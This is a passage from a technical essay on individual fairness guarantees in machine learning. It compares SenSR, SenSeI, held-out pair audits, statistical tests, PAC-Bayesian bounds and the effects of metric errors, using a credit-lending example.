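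An idea from the later SenSeI paper easily repairs the gap. The worst-case loss is at most M, and the dual formula shows that it is at least λε when λ is optimal. The optimal λ is therefore at most M/ε, whether or not the loss is smooth. The middle term becomes 48MD²/(ε√n), which is larger than before when ε is small but applies to every model with a bounded loss and finite entropy.

### Accuracy and fairness in one number

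Proposition 3.2 bounds the rise of the trained model, which minimises the worst-case loss on the sample. If H contains a model whose worst-case loss in the population is at most δ\*, then the trained model's rise is at most δ\* + 2δₙ. The proof gives a slightly stronger result, that the trained model's ordinary loss plus its rise is at most δ\* + 2δₙ.

A small δ\* requires a model that is both fair and accurate. In the earlier population where everyone has a credit score of 700 and half will repay, every perfectly fair predictor has an error of 50%, so δ\* is 0.5 and the proposition permits a rise of 0.5 even with unlimited data. SenSR would choose a fair model in this population, but the proposition does not show this. Yurochkin and colleagues consider fair training futile if all the fair models in H perform poorly. A regulator who requires fairness would still want the fair model, and PACF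 learning guarantees one.

The rise in loss can also miss unequal treatment. Suppose applicants B and C have the same score, but the model gives B a 0.80 probability of repaying and C a 0.40 probability. B then defaults and C repays. Because the model is wrong about both, swapping their positions lowers both losses. The pair therefore contributes no rise, and SenSR's measure misses the 40-point gap between two identical applicants.

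Yurochkin and colleagues also show that the rise generalises, and propose using its sample value as a certificate of fairness. Their Proposition 3.3, as printed, bounds how far the sample value can exceed the population value. A certificate needs the reverse bound, which the same proof also gives, so the certificate is sound apart from the assumption about L.

### SenSeI's guarantee

SenSeI compares the model's outputs with one another and ignores outcomes. A constant predictor has R(h) = 0 however inaccurate it is, and the lender can estimate R(h) from applicants whose loans are still running. Let D_X be the largest distance between two people and D_Y the largest difference between two outputs, both 1 for the lender, and let J be the entropy integral of the differences in treatment. Yurochkin and Sun's Theorem 3.1 states that, with probability at least 1 − t,

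$$\sup_{h\in H}|\widehat R(h)-R(h)|\ \le\ \frac{48\,(J+D_XD_Y/\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}+D_Y\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/t)}{2n}},$$

where R̂(h) is the same measure with the sample in place of the population. The theorem needs no smoothness condition, so it covers the model that refuses one town.

Yurochkin and Sun train a model by minimising the empirical loss plus ρR̂(h), with a weight ρ that the lender chooses. They prove that the model's weighted sum in the population is nearly as low as that of the best model in H. This gives a fairness guarantee even if no fair model is accurate. Approving everyone has a loss of 20% and R(h) = 0, so any model that does as well on the weighted sum has R(h) of at most 0.2/ρ. With ρ = 40 that is 0.005, plus sampling error. The guarantee covers only the weighted sum, and a lender with a fixed legal limit has to find a suitable ρ by trial.

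R(h) is an average, so it can be small even if a few people are treated very differently from someone similar. Yurochkin and Sun prove that if R(h) ≤ δ, at most a share δ/τ of people have somebody within distance ε whose treatment differs from theirs by τ or more. With δ = 0.01, up to 10% of people may have a comparable person treated at least 10 points differently, and up to 1% may face the largest possible difference.

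Small groups nevertheless fare better than under a limit on random pairs. In the earlier example, newcomers to credit make up 10% of applicants and all have identical scores, but the lender approves or refuses them by date of birth. That rule passed the random-pair test at α = 0.01. It fails under uniform individual fairness because every newcomer has an identical counterpart who received the opposite decision, which makes the violation rate 10%. In general, for a group that makes up a share p of the population, the random-pair test limits the violation rate among pairs within the group to α/p². Uniform individual fairness limits the share of members who have a similar counterpart treated too differently to α/p. A group whose share is smaller than α can still receive arbitrary treatment if nobody outside it is comparable to its members.

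### How the sample sizes compare

Once the lender fixes the predictor and the metric, each person's worst neighbour depends only on that person, so n records give n independent observations without matching. With a thousand candidate predictors, 2,120 people are enough to estimate every violation rate under uniform individual fairness to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, whereas matching needed 4,240.

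For infinite classes, the published constants are as discouraging as Rothblum and Yona's. The next table is for linear predictors with ten features, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. These settings give J ≈ 4.3 and ε = 0.1.

| Measure | Method of proof | People |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate on random pairs, extra slack 0.1 | Ramp, published constants | 82 million |
| ℓ1 fairness loss on random pairs | Rademacher bound | 2,300 |
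| SenSeI's R(h) | Theorem 3.1 | 47 million |
| SenSeI's R(h) | Rounded weights and prices | 4,900 |

The last row uses the rounding argument from the section on sample sizes. Every weight vector lies within 0.005 of one of 401¹⁰ vectors, and every price between 0 and 10 lies within 0.0025 of one of 2,000 prices. Rounding both changes each person's term by at most 0.0075, and a union bound over all the combinations completes the argument. This replaces the factor 1/ε in Theorem 3.1 with a logarithm, so that factor comes from the method of proof and not from the problem. All these bounds shrink like 1/√n if the other quantities stay fixed.

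If the weights have bounded length, the sample size needed for random pairs does not depend on the number of features, but the sample size needed for a worst-case search sometimes does. Suppose N people are equally likely, and each group of them has one invented form at distance 0.1 from its members. All other distances are 0.2. Each invented form has its own feature, and a linear predictor that puts all its weight on that feature gives the form a probability of 1 and everyone else 0.5. If the lender samples at most half of the population and ε = 0.1, the predictor for the unsampled group's form has no violations on the sample. Yet at least half of the population has a neighbour whose probability differs from theirs by 50 percentage points. The example is extreme because it takes 2ᴺ features, but it rules out a bound that does not depend on the number of features at all.

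### The experiments of 2019 and 2020

Yurochkin and colleagues first tested SenSR on a network that classifies words as positive or negative. With ordinary training, the network reached 95% accuracy on held-out words but gave people's names very different scores. They used a metric that puts all names at distance zero from each other. To build it, they took a list of popular baby names in New York City and made the metric ignore the 50 main directions in which the names' numerical representations vary. They then compared average scores for 94 names typical of white and African-American men and women. To test something other than names, they also compared the sentences "Let's go get Italian food" and "Let's go get Mexican food". The table shows averages over ten runs.

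| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Robust, with ordinary distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| SenSR, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SenSR, the 94 test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

The second row uses the same kind of robust training without a fair metric. That alone achieved nearly half of the reduction in the race gap that SenSR achieved with the baby names, and about three quarters of its reduction in the other two gaps. The last row uses a metric built from the test names themselves, which narrows the gaps between names further but leaves a wider gap between cuisines. Yurochkin and colleagues call this effect fairness over-fitting. Uniform convergence does not prevent it, because it covers new people under the same metric, not comparisons that the metric omits.

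With SenSR, 93.4% of predictions on the Adult income data, which covers 45,222 people, stayed the same when "husband" was changed to "wife", up from 84.8%. For changes of gender and race, the share rose from 86.5% to 98.4%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for high and low earners, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. Removing the sensitive directions from the data kept all predictions the same when gender and race changed, but only 86.8% when "husband" was changed to "wife".

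Yurochkin and Sun compared SenSeI with SenSR on two language tasks. The first was detecting toxic comments, where consistency means making the same decision after swapping any of 50 words, such as "gay" and "straight". The second was predicting which of 28 occupations a person has from their online biography, using 400,000 biographies. Here, consistency means making the same prediction after swapping male and female names and pronouns. They also tested counterfactual logit pairing, which penalises the change in output after a random swap rather than the worst one.

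| Training | Toxicity, balanced accuracy | Toxicity, consistency | Occupation, balanced accuracy | Occupation, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |
| Random swaps | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |

All three fair methods clearly beat ordinary training. On toxic comments, SenSeI's consistency was 4.4 points higher than SenSR's, but the reported variation was about as large, at four to five points. It was only one point higher than with random swaps, so these results don't show that the worst-case search works better. On Adult, SenSeI reduced balanced accuracy to 76.8%.

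These experiments do not test the theorems directly. Yurochkin and Sun measured differences between raw network scores, which have no natural upper limit, while Theorem 3.1 requires one. For toxic comments they also set ε = 0, where the theorem's bound is infinite, and searched only among forms at distance zero.

### Later finite-sample results

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Through the Lens of Structural Causal Models* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2024) extends SenSR's approach to metrics that come from a causal model. Each person has "twins", the versions of that person the causal model predicts for other values of a sensitive attribute. Changing someone's gender may also change the education and income the model predicts for them, so a twin's features can be quite different from the original person's. The metric puts twins at distance zero. Many earlier duality theorems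 require different people to be a positive distance apart, so the paper proves one that does not. The adversary tries every twin and then searches around each one, with the usual penalty for distance.

For linear causal models and several common losses, the search has an exact solution. If the budget is on plain distance and the sensitive attribute has a limited range, the worst-case loss equals the loss of each person's worst twin, averaged over people, plus a penalty on the model's weights. Training then needs no inner search.

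Their finite-sample theorem compares the trained model's worst-case loss with the best in H. Write r for the budget, measured as the p-th root of the average p-th power of distance. If the metric is exact, the difference is at most

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big[96\,\mathfrak C+96\,L\,D^p\,r^{1-p}+2\sqrt2\,M\sqrt{\ln(2/t)}\Big]$$

with probability at least 1 − 2t. For p = 2, the first two terms are exactly twice those of SenSR's bound, as one would expect when comparing two models. For p = 1 the budget disappears from the bound. So the growth of SenSR's bound for small budgets comes from squaring the distance, at least for losses smooth enough to have a finite L.

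Ehyaei and colleagues also trained logistic regression on Adult, COMPAS and simulated data, with 100 random seeds. They measured the share of people for whom somebody within distance 0.05 or 0.01 received the opposite decision. For yes-or-no rules, this share is the violation rate of uniform individual fairness. Their method had the lowest violation rate in every setting, with slightly lower accuracy than ordinary training.

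Two results from 2025 show the benefit of a fixed budget. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness and includes a classical guarantee that the true population lies within some Wasserstein distance of the sample. With n records in k dimensions, for large k, that distance shrinks only about as fast as n^(−1/k). With 5,000 records and ten dimensions it is about 0.43, ignoring constants, so a budget large enough to contain the true population would let the adversary move people almost anywhere. SenSR and SenSeI avoid this problem because they fix the budget at a value chosen for fairness and compare two worst cases. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) bounds the loss under shifts in the data. Its bound depends on how many small balls it takes to cover the space of records, not on the number of model parameters. The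 number of balls can grow exponentially with the dimension, as it does for perfectly fair prediction.

### When the search falls short

Every theorem here assumes that the adversary finds the true maximum. In practice, SenSR and SenSeI take a few dozen gradient steps from each record, and SenSeI took ten for toxic comments. A neural network's output can have many local peaks, and gradient steps may stop at one below the maximum. A failed search always makes the model look fairer than it is. Adding records does not fix this, because the search can fail for all of them.

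The lender can safely replace the inner maximum with any upper bound on it, since the dual formula then still gives an upper bound on R̂(h). Exact solvers can also prove that no worse neighbour exists. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* describes how they do this for individual fairness. They place two copies of the network side by side, restrict the inputs to comparable people and check whether the outputs can differ by more than a tolerance. But the survey still finds a large gap in 2026 between the networks these methods can fully verify and those in use.

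For some metrics, no efficient search exists. Under the hidden-counterpart metrics from the hardness theorem, the predictor that reads the first bit treats every person differently from their counterpart, so it violates uniform individual fairness for everyone. Random pairs almost never reveal this, and finding a counterpart means inverting the pseudorandom generator. Under these metrics, any predictor with a violation rate of at most α has an error of at least (1 − α)(1 − γ)/2, while under the nearly indistinguishable metrics without counterparts, an accurate predictor is fair. The earlier argument therefore applies again, and if one-way functions exist, no polynomial-time learner can be both fair in this sense and competitive for every metric.

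### Neighbours who do not exist

The search can also be too strict. An invented form may combine answers that no real applicant would give, such as an age of 19 and 30 years in the same job. If the model scores such a form oddly, the measure counts unfairness that affects no real person. A lender that trains its model against these forms may make it less accurate for real applicants.

Restricting the search to people in the records prevents this but brings back the problem of the missing town. The 2026 survey has a less obvious restriction. Its formula for SenSeI's measure requires both x and x' to follow the population's distribution, while Yurochkin and Sun's definition fixes only the distribution of x. The added requirement excludes impossible people, but it also stops the adversary from using any kind of person more often than they occur in the population. A town with one in 5,000 applicants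 then affects at most 0.04% of the comparisons, the same share as with random pairs.

A workable compromise is to let the lender invent only plausible forms. For example, the lender could change only the fields that the metric ignores and reject forms with contradictory answers. The sample-size arguments still hold if the lender fixes these rules before looking at the records, because the set of permitted neighbours is then known in advance, as the metric is. The rules become part of the fairness standard, since they leave a model's treatment of excluded forms unrestricted.

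## Are the bounds tight enough to use on real data?

Bounds that cover a whole class of predictors are mostly too loose for a lender with 5,000 records. Rothblum and Yona's theorem requires a sample of 82 million people in the linear example. But the lender can train its model on some of its records and count violations on the rest, which need to include only a few hundred people.

### Checking one finished predictor

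Suppose the lender sets some records aside before training. Once the model is final, it matches those people into N disjoint pairs. The model was fixed without looking at these pairs, so the N verdicts are independent zeros and ones, and each has mean V_γ(h). With probability at least 1 − δ, Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$V_\gamma(h)\ \le\ \widehat V_\gamma(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

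With 95% confidence, 150 pairs (300 people) reduce the last term to 0.1, and about 15,000 pairs reduce it to 0.01. The section on sample sizes gives 185 pairs instead of 150 because it limits the error in both directions, while a regulator only needs to know that the rate is not too high. The number of features or weights does not appear in the formula, so a deep network needs no more pairs than a linear rule.

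Hoeffding's inequality requires more data than necessary when violations are rare. If the true violation rate were above 1%, the chance of finding no violations in 299 pairs would be below 5%, so finding none among 598 people is enough to certify a rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 people set aside, the lender can find one violation among the 500 pairs and still certify the same limit. A model with a true rate of 0.2% would pass this 500-pair test only about 74% of the time, so the lender should aim for a rate well below 1%.

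The held-out people must not have influenced the choice of model. A model could memorise the lender's records, give everyone in them a probability of 0.5, and decide all other applications by date of birth. It would have no violations among the people in the records, however many it had among other applicants.

Repeated testing causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the lender trains 300 variants, all with a true violation rate of 2%, and tests each one on the same 299 pairs. Each variant has a 0.24% chance of showing no violations. If the results were independent, there would be a 51% chance that at least one variant showed none. The lender can correct for this by dividing δ by the number of models, which applies the union bound for finite classes again. For a thousand models and an error of 0.1, the number of pairs required rises from 150 to 496.

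That correction must cover every model the lender might have tested. If the lender learns only whether each model passed, and stops at the first pass, it could have written down the sequence of models in advance, so the number to correct for is the length of that sequence. If the lender looks at which pairs failed and repairs the model on them, the held-out records have become training data, and the lender needs new held-out records.

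A check also cannot find a fair model, so the lender could train one model after another and see each of them fail. Uniform convergence rules this out, because any predictor in H that looks fair enough in training is also fair in the population. The lender can also use it to calculate how many records to collect before training anything. A fairness check also does not compare the model with the most accurate fair predictor in H, which is the other half of PACF learning.

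### When similar pairs are rare

Suppose the regulator cares most about pairs of applicants whose scores are within 10 points of each other. If scores are spread evenly between 300 and 850, these make up 3.6% of random pairs. The lender could bound the violation rate among all pairs and divide by 0.036, but this also makes the error about 28 times larger. Reducing the error to 0.1 would then take about 116,000 pairs.

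The lender needs fewer pairs if it discards the dissimilar ones first. The remaining pairs are independent draws from the similar ones, so the lender needs 150 of them, which means drawing about 4,200 random pairs. If a share q of pairs is similar, the requirement falls from 150/q² to 150/q random pairs. For the earlier metric with five features, only about 0.5% of pairs are close enough for a violation, so the requirement is still about 31,000.

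Knowing the metric helps much more, because the auditor can choose whom to pair. It can divide the range of scores into 55 bands, each 10 points wide, and pair the people within each band in order of arrival. At most one person per band is left unpaired, so 5,000 held-out records give more than 2,470 similar pairs, compared with about 90 from a random matching. Given the number of people in each band, the people in it are independent draws from the band's population, so the pairs are independent and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The error is 2.5 percentage points, instead of 13 with the random matching.

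This audit measures a slightly different rate because it counts each person once, whereas people with common scores appear in more of the random similar pairs. It also never compares applicants with scores of 699 and 701, because they fall into different bands. The auditor can compare them in a second audit with the bands shifted by five points, allowing each audit half of δ.

With five features, the auditor can divide each feature into six equal ranges, which gives 7,776 cells. If the features are independent and evenly spread, 5,000 people then yield about 1,100 pairs that the metric restricts, instead of about 12. But the metric still permits an average difference of about 0.53 within these pairs. To limit the permitted difference to 0.25, the auditor would need 3.2 million cells and could expect about four pairs. To compare near-identical applicants under such a metric, the auditor has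 to invent the second applicant's form.

Another option is to count every similar pair in the records. With 5,000 people, about 450,000 pairs have scores within 10 points, but these pairs are not independent because each person appears in many of them. Suppose the lender refuses 0.5% of applicants at random and approves everyone else, so about 1% of similar pairs are violations. The standard error of that rate is about 0.2 percentage points, because the rate depends on how many applicants were refused, and the sample contains only about 25 of them. Treating the pairs as independent would give a standard error of 0.015 points, about 13 times too small. The auditor therefore has to calculate the error over people, for example by resampling people instead of pairs.

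### A test that searches for similar people

*Statistical inference for individual fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) develops a test for a finished model that does not depend on finding similar people in the records. For each person in an audit sample, the test uses SenSR's gradient search to look for a similar point where the model's loss is higher. It then divides the loss there by the original loss.

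If similar people get similar treatment, the average ratio should be close to 1. Maity and colleagues set the tolerance at 1.25, which they adapt from the four-fifths rule in US employment guidelines. Under that rule, the selection rate of every group should be at least 80% of the highest group's. Let S be the average ratio over n people and s its standard deviation. The test rejects the claim that the model is fair if

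$$S-1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}>1.25.$$

For large n, the test wrongly rejects a model within the tolerance at most 5% of the time. The model must be independent of the audit sample. An earlier test, in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness* (2020), worked only when the number of possible records was finite, because its theory assumed an exact search for the worst position. Maity and colleagues avoid this assumption by defining the ratio through a fixed number of gradient steps, which need not reach the maximum.

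They audited four small neural networks on the Adult and COMPAS data, using ten random splits of each dataset. The table gives the average lower limit, the left-hand side of the inequality.

| Training | Adult, balanced accuracy | Adult, lower limit | Adult, rejected | COMPAS, balanced accuracy | COMPAS, lower limit | COMPAS, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 67.5% | 2.39 | 10 of 10 |
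| Sensitive directions removed | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 64.1% | 1.16 | 2 of 10 |
| Group fairness | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 65.2% | 1.76 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 64.0% | 1.10 | 0 of 10 |

The group-fairness method nearly eliminated the gender gap in error rates on Adult, but had the worst individual fairness of the four. The Adult audits used about 9,000 people each, so the test can detect large differences between models with an ordinary amount of data.

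A pass is weaker evidence than a rejection, because fairness is the test's null hypothesis. With 100 people, an average ratio of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 2, the lower limit is 1.17, so the model passes even though its measured ratio is above the tolerance of 1.25. A regulator who wants proof of fairness should require the *upper* limit, here 1.83, to be below the tolerance. Even this stricter test would cover only the unfairness that the search finds. Maity and colleagues give no general guarantee that the test will reject an unfair model. They recommend running the search for as long as the budget allows, and used 500 steps on the Adult dataset.

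The ratio also does not convert into a violation rate. Suppose an applicant repaid, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of repayment. Lowering that probability from 0.99 to 0.95 multiplies the loss by 5.1, but lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 multiplies the loss by only 1.36, although the second change in treatment is larger.

Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, used the same ratio for networks with three hidden layers trained with SenSeI. They preferred it to the largest violation over all pairs, which can vary widely. On five datasets, the ratio under the true metric was between 0.996 and 1.003, with three of the values below 1. An exact search could never produce a value below 1, because it can always leave a person's features unchanged, so these results may partly reflect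 a weak search.

### Ranking subgroups by the data they need

In *Fairness Sample Complexity and the Case for Human Intervention*, Balashankar and Lees tried to use the uniform convergence theorem to guide data collection. They divided the Adult and German Credit datasets into subgroups and trained a logistic regression on each. To estimate a subgroup's Rademacher complexity, they multiplied the largest norm of its feature vectors by the norm of the trained weights, then divided by √m. The theorem's sample size is proportional to m times the square of this estimate, which gives the ranking in the last column.

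| Dataset | Subgroup | People | Estimated complexity | Data needed (4 = most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Black women | 2,129 | 0.113 | 1 |
| Adult | White women | 8,642 | 1.002 | 3 |
| Adult | Black men | 2,616 | 2.998 | 4 |
| Adult | White men | 19,174 | 0.649 | 2 |
| German | Separated men | 50 | 1.776 | 3 |
| German | Separated or married women | 310 | 1.051 | 4 |
| German | Single men | 548 | 0.349 | 2 |
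| German | Married men | 92 | 0.001 | 1 |

Balashankar and Lees conclude that anyone extending the Adult data should give priority to black men. They report only a ranking because the theorem gives the sample size only up to an unspecified constant factor, which cancels when we compare two subgroups but is needed to calculate a number of people. Even if the constant were 1, the required sample would be about 700 million black men at tolerances of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Five of the eight complexities also exceed 1/2, the value for the class of all predictors, so as they stand they provide no guarantee.

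The ranking is fragile. The estimated needs of white men and white women differ by only 7%. The norms come from models trained on the same data, whereas the theorem requires the lender to fix the class in advance. Married men in the German data rank as needing the least data, although there are only 92 of them. Their complexity of 0.001 means the trained weights can move anyone's score by at most about 0.01. They rank lowest because the regression learned almost nothing about them, which made its rule nearly constant and therefore easy to certify as fair.

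The paper calls its sample sizes lower bounds, but the theorem gives a sufficient number, so a smaller sample may be enough. If the 2,616 black men had not been used in training, they could be split into 1,308 pairs, enough to bound a finished model's violation rate within the group to within 3.4 percentage points. For the 50 separated men, the error would be 24 points. The German data contain no single women, so neither method works for them without new records.

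### How much the model reveals about its training data

Uniform bounds are loose partly because they cover predictors that the learner would never output. Information-theoretic bounds instead depend on the mutual information I(h;S) between the learned predictor h and the training sample S. This is zero if the predictor is independent of the people it was trained on, and grows as the predictor reveals more about them.

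Laakom and colleagues proved bounds of this kind for group fairness. For the difference between two groups' average predictions, the expected gap between new people and the training sample is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac n2\;\mathbb E\left[\left(\frac1{n_0+2}+\frac1{n_1+2}\right)^2\right]I(h;S)},$$

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. For two large groups of equal size, this is about √(8·I(h;S)/n). If one group makes up 10% of the sample, the bound is 2.8 times as large. This led Laakom and colleagues to draw half of each training batch from each group. For one method on COMPAS with 2,500 training records, the gender gap on new people fell from 0.026 to 0.003.

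This bound can be useless for a neural network because the weights can reveal so much about the sample. Laakom and colleagues' sharper version starts with n pairs of people and flips a coin for each pair to decide who goes into the training set. It then measures how much one can infer about a coin flip from a single number, the difference between two fairness losses. They report that the sharper bound closely follows the true gap for neural networks on COMPAS and Adult. However, each point in their experiments took 1,050 runs, and the bound applies only to the average result of a training procedure. It can help a lender choose between procedures, but it does not certify the particular model the lender will use.

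The basic argument needs little change for a metric. Each verdict on a matched pair lies between 0 and 1, and for any fixed predictor the verdicts on n/2 pairs are independent. The standard information-theoretic argument then gives

$$\Big|\,\mathbb E\big[V_\gamma(h)-\widehat V_\gamma(h)\big]\Big|\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{I(h;S)}{n}}.$$

The bound has no ramp and no extra slack. A learner that chooses among a thousand predictors has I(h;S) ≤ ln 1,000, so with 5,000 people the expected gap is at most 3.7 percentage points. For networks, the difficulty is with the coin-flip version, because whether a pair belongs to the training set now depends on two coins. A natural starting point would be a 2024 technique by Dong and colleagues for losses that involve several people at once. Laakom and colleagues build on it, but their theorems cover only group standards.

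### PAC-Bayesian bounds

A PAC-Bayesian bound applies to a learner that fixes a prior distribution π over predictors before it uses the data, then outputs a new distribution ρ. The bound gets looser as ρ moves further from π, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(ρ‖π), because a learner that stays close to its prior has little opportunity to overfit.

PAC-Bayes bounds matter for deep learning because they have given informative results where uniform bounds could not. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017), Dziugaite and Roy bounded the error of randomised networks with millions of parameters. A bound on an error rate is vacuous if it is 100% or more. They note that bounds based on VC dimension are vacuous on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, for a network whose first layer has as few as 72 units. A basic PAC-Bayes bound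 can also be vacuous, as in an example from *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) with a 100-unit network and a million records.

*PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) trains models by directly minimising bounds on error and group unfairness, so each model comes with its own guarantees on both. The models are weighted votes among rules that each compare one feature with a threshold. The next table compares the bounds with results on held-out data when the fairness measure is the gap in positive predictions between men and women. MEPS is a US survey of medical spending.

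| Dataset | People | Error, bound | Error, measured | Gender gap, bound | Gender gap, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 48,842 | 21.5% | 20.3% | 5.3% | 3.8% |
| COMPAS | 5,278 | 40.3% | 36.3% | 24.2% | 14.9% |
| German Credit | 1,000 | 37.0% | 29.4% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| MEPS | 15,839 | 21.9% | 15.1% | 39.8% | 4.5% |

On Adult, a regulator could use these bounds as they are. On MEPS, which has the most features, the bound is nearly nine times the measured gap. Bastian and colleagues attribute this to the final steps of training, which turn a random choice of rule into a single vote and work less well with many features. The German result is less impressive than it looks because about 70% of the people in that dataset have good credit, so approving everyone would have an error of about 30% and no gap.

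To adapt the method to a metric, we can replace people with N matched pairs. The PAC-Bayesian theorem that Bastian and colleagues use then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ for every ρ at once,

$$\mathrm{kl}\Big(\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}\widehat V_\gamma(h)\,\Big\|\,\mathbb E_{h\sim\rho}V_\gamma(h)\Big)\ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{N},$$

where kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Suppose the lender uses 2,500 pairs and finds no violations. If KL(ρ‖π) is 50, the average true violation rate is at most 2.3% with 95% confidence. If it is 5,000, the bound is 87%.

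Replacing a random predictor with a single one is easier under metric fairness than under group fairness. Bastian and colleagues give an example of two rules that favour opposite groups as strongly as possible. A random choice between them has no gap on average, although both rules are completely unfair, so a bound for the random choice does not bound the unfairness of the vote. Unfairness under a metric cannot cancel like this, because the ℓ1 fairness loss takes the absolute difference within each pair before averaging over rules. If h̄(x) is the average of h(x) over ρ, the triangle inequality gives ξ(h̄) ≤ E_ρ[ξ(h)]. The lender can therefore bound the average ℓ1 loss in the same way and use h̄ as its single predictor. The prediction error |h(x) − y| is linear in h(x), so the error of h̄ is exactly the average error.

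For a deep network, the lender would still have to find weights that are both accurate and fair while keeping KL(ρ‖π) small compared with the number of pairs. *Fine-grained Analysis of Non-parametric Estimation for Pairwise Learning* (2023) proves generalisation results for losses on pairs and applies them to deep networks, but does not deal with fairness. It is unclear whether anyone has computed a bound on metric fairness for a deep network that is small enough to be useful. A lender that wants to use such a network can hold out 598 people and look for violations.

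## What happens if the metric is wrong or the sample is not representative?

A lender that finds no violations among 598 held-out people has certified its model only under the metric it used and for the population those people came from. If the metric is wrong or the population changes, the lender will not discover the problem by testing more records from the same source.

### Errors in the metric

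Let d\* be the right metric and d the one the lender uses. Suppose the two differ by at most η on all but a share β of pairs. Then a predictor that is (α,γ)-approximately metric-fair under d is (α + β, γ + η)-approximately metric-fair under d\*.

This holds because any pair with |h(x) − h(x')| > d\*(x,x') + γ + η is either one of the exceptional pairs or violates the condition under d. The share of exceptional pairs is at most β. For any other such pair, d\*(x,x') + η ≥ d(x,x'), so |h(x) − h(x')| > d(x,x') + γ, and the share of pairs that violate the condition in this way is at most α.

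Suppose 2% of applicants have serious mistakes in their credit files, and everyone else's score is within 5 points of the correct one. About 4% of pairs then include someone with a serious mistake. In the other pairs, the gap between the two applicants' scores is off by at most 10 points, or 0.05 in the regulator's distance. A rule that is (0.01, 0.05)-fair under the recorded scores is therefore only guaranteed to be (0.05, 0.10)-fair under the correct ones, and most of the permitted violations come from the files with serious mistakes.

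Systematic errors in the metric are more harmful. If past discrimination has lowered the scores of a tenth of applicants by 40 points, the distance between a member of that group and someone outside it can be wrong by 0.2. Such pairs make up 18% of all pairs, so the lender must add either 0.2 to γ or 0.18 to α. Collecting more data does not help, because the sample contains no information about the correct distance.

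Only overestimates of d harm fairness. If d is too small, the lender treats people more alike than it has to and loses accuracy. In PACF learning, the accuracy guarantee then compares the lender's predictor only with predictors that are (α − ε_α − β, γ − ε_γ − η)-fair under d\*. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.04, no predictor meets that standard, so the lender has no accuracy guarantee.

The proof of uniform convergence also assumes that the metric is the same for every predictor. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of multi-task models where the permitted difference in predictions depends on distances inside each model's own representation of the data. Spreading out a model's representation can improve its result in such an audit without making its predictions more consistent. Ding and colleagues instead choose one tolerance from reference data and apply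 it to every model.

### Metric errors in a worst-case search

SenSR, which trains a model against an adversary who moves people to comparable positions, is more sensitive to the metric. Yurochkin and colleagues assume that the squared distance is wrong by at most δ_c·D² for every pair, where D is the largest distance between two people. Their bound on the gap between worst-case losses in the sample and the population then gains the term

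$$\frac{L\,\delta_c\,D^2}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

This term comes from the dual formula. The adversary can move the data by an average squared distance of at most ε, and an error in the metric acts like an increase in ε. Each unit of increase raises the worst-case loss by at most the dual variable λ, which never exceeds L/√ε. Multiplying this bound by the error δ_c·D² gives the term.

β has no counterpart, because the adversary could send everyone to the one place where the metric is badly wrong. The metric error term also does not shrink as the sample grows. If the lender estimates the metric from data, this error slows overall convergence only when δ_c falls more slowly than 1/√n.

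Suppose every distance under d is within 0.05 of the correct distance under d\*, and no distance exceeds 1. Squared distances can then be wrong by up to 0.1. With a budget of ε = 0.01 and L = 1, the extra term in the bound is 1, which is the largest possible loss, so the bound is useless. The lender can fix this by training with a larger budget. Any move with a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.1 under d\* has a root-mean-square distance of at most 0.15 under d, so a budget of 0.15² = 0.0225 covers every move that d\* allows. Training is then stricter than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

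Learned metrics can have errors that more data does not remove. Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, learn metrics from groups of people or words that humans consider comparable. One of their methods finds the main directions in which members of a group differ and builds a metric that ignores those directions. Its error has a part that shrinks like 1/√n and a bias of at most 1/(r − 1). Here r measures how large the variation along the sensitive directions is relative to the variation from everything else, including relevant differences between supposedly comparable people. With r = 11, the bias bound is 0.1 however many comparisons the lender collects. For the SenSR term above to be at most 0.1, r would have to be at least 101.

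In 2026, Olson and colleagues estimated a metric from answers to questions of the form "is person i more similar to j or to k?", trained networks to be fair under the estimate, and then measured fairness under the true metric. On five datasets, the two fairness ratios differed by 0.14% to 0.60%.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were favourable. Olson and colleagues drew the true metric at random from the family their method fits, and simulated the answers. Their procedure used about 840,000 answers for 120 people. All the ratios were close to 1, but a network that treats everyone nearly alike would produce such ratios under any metric.

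### A changed population

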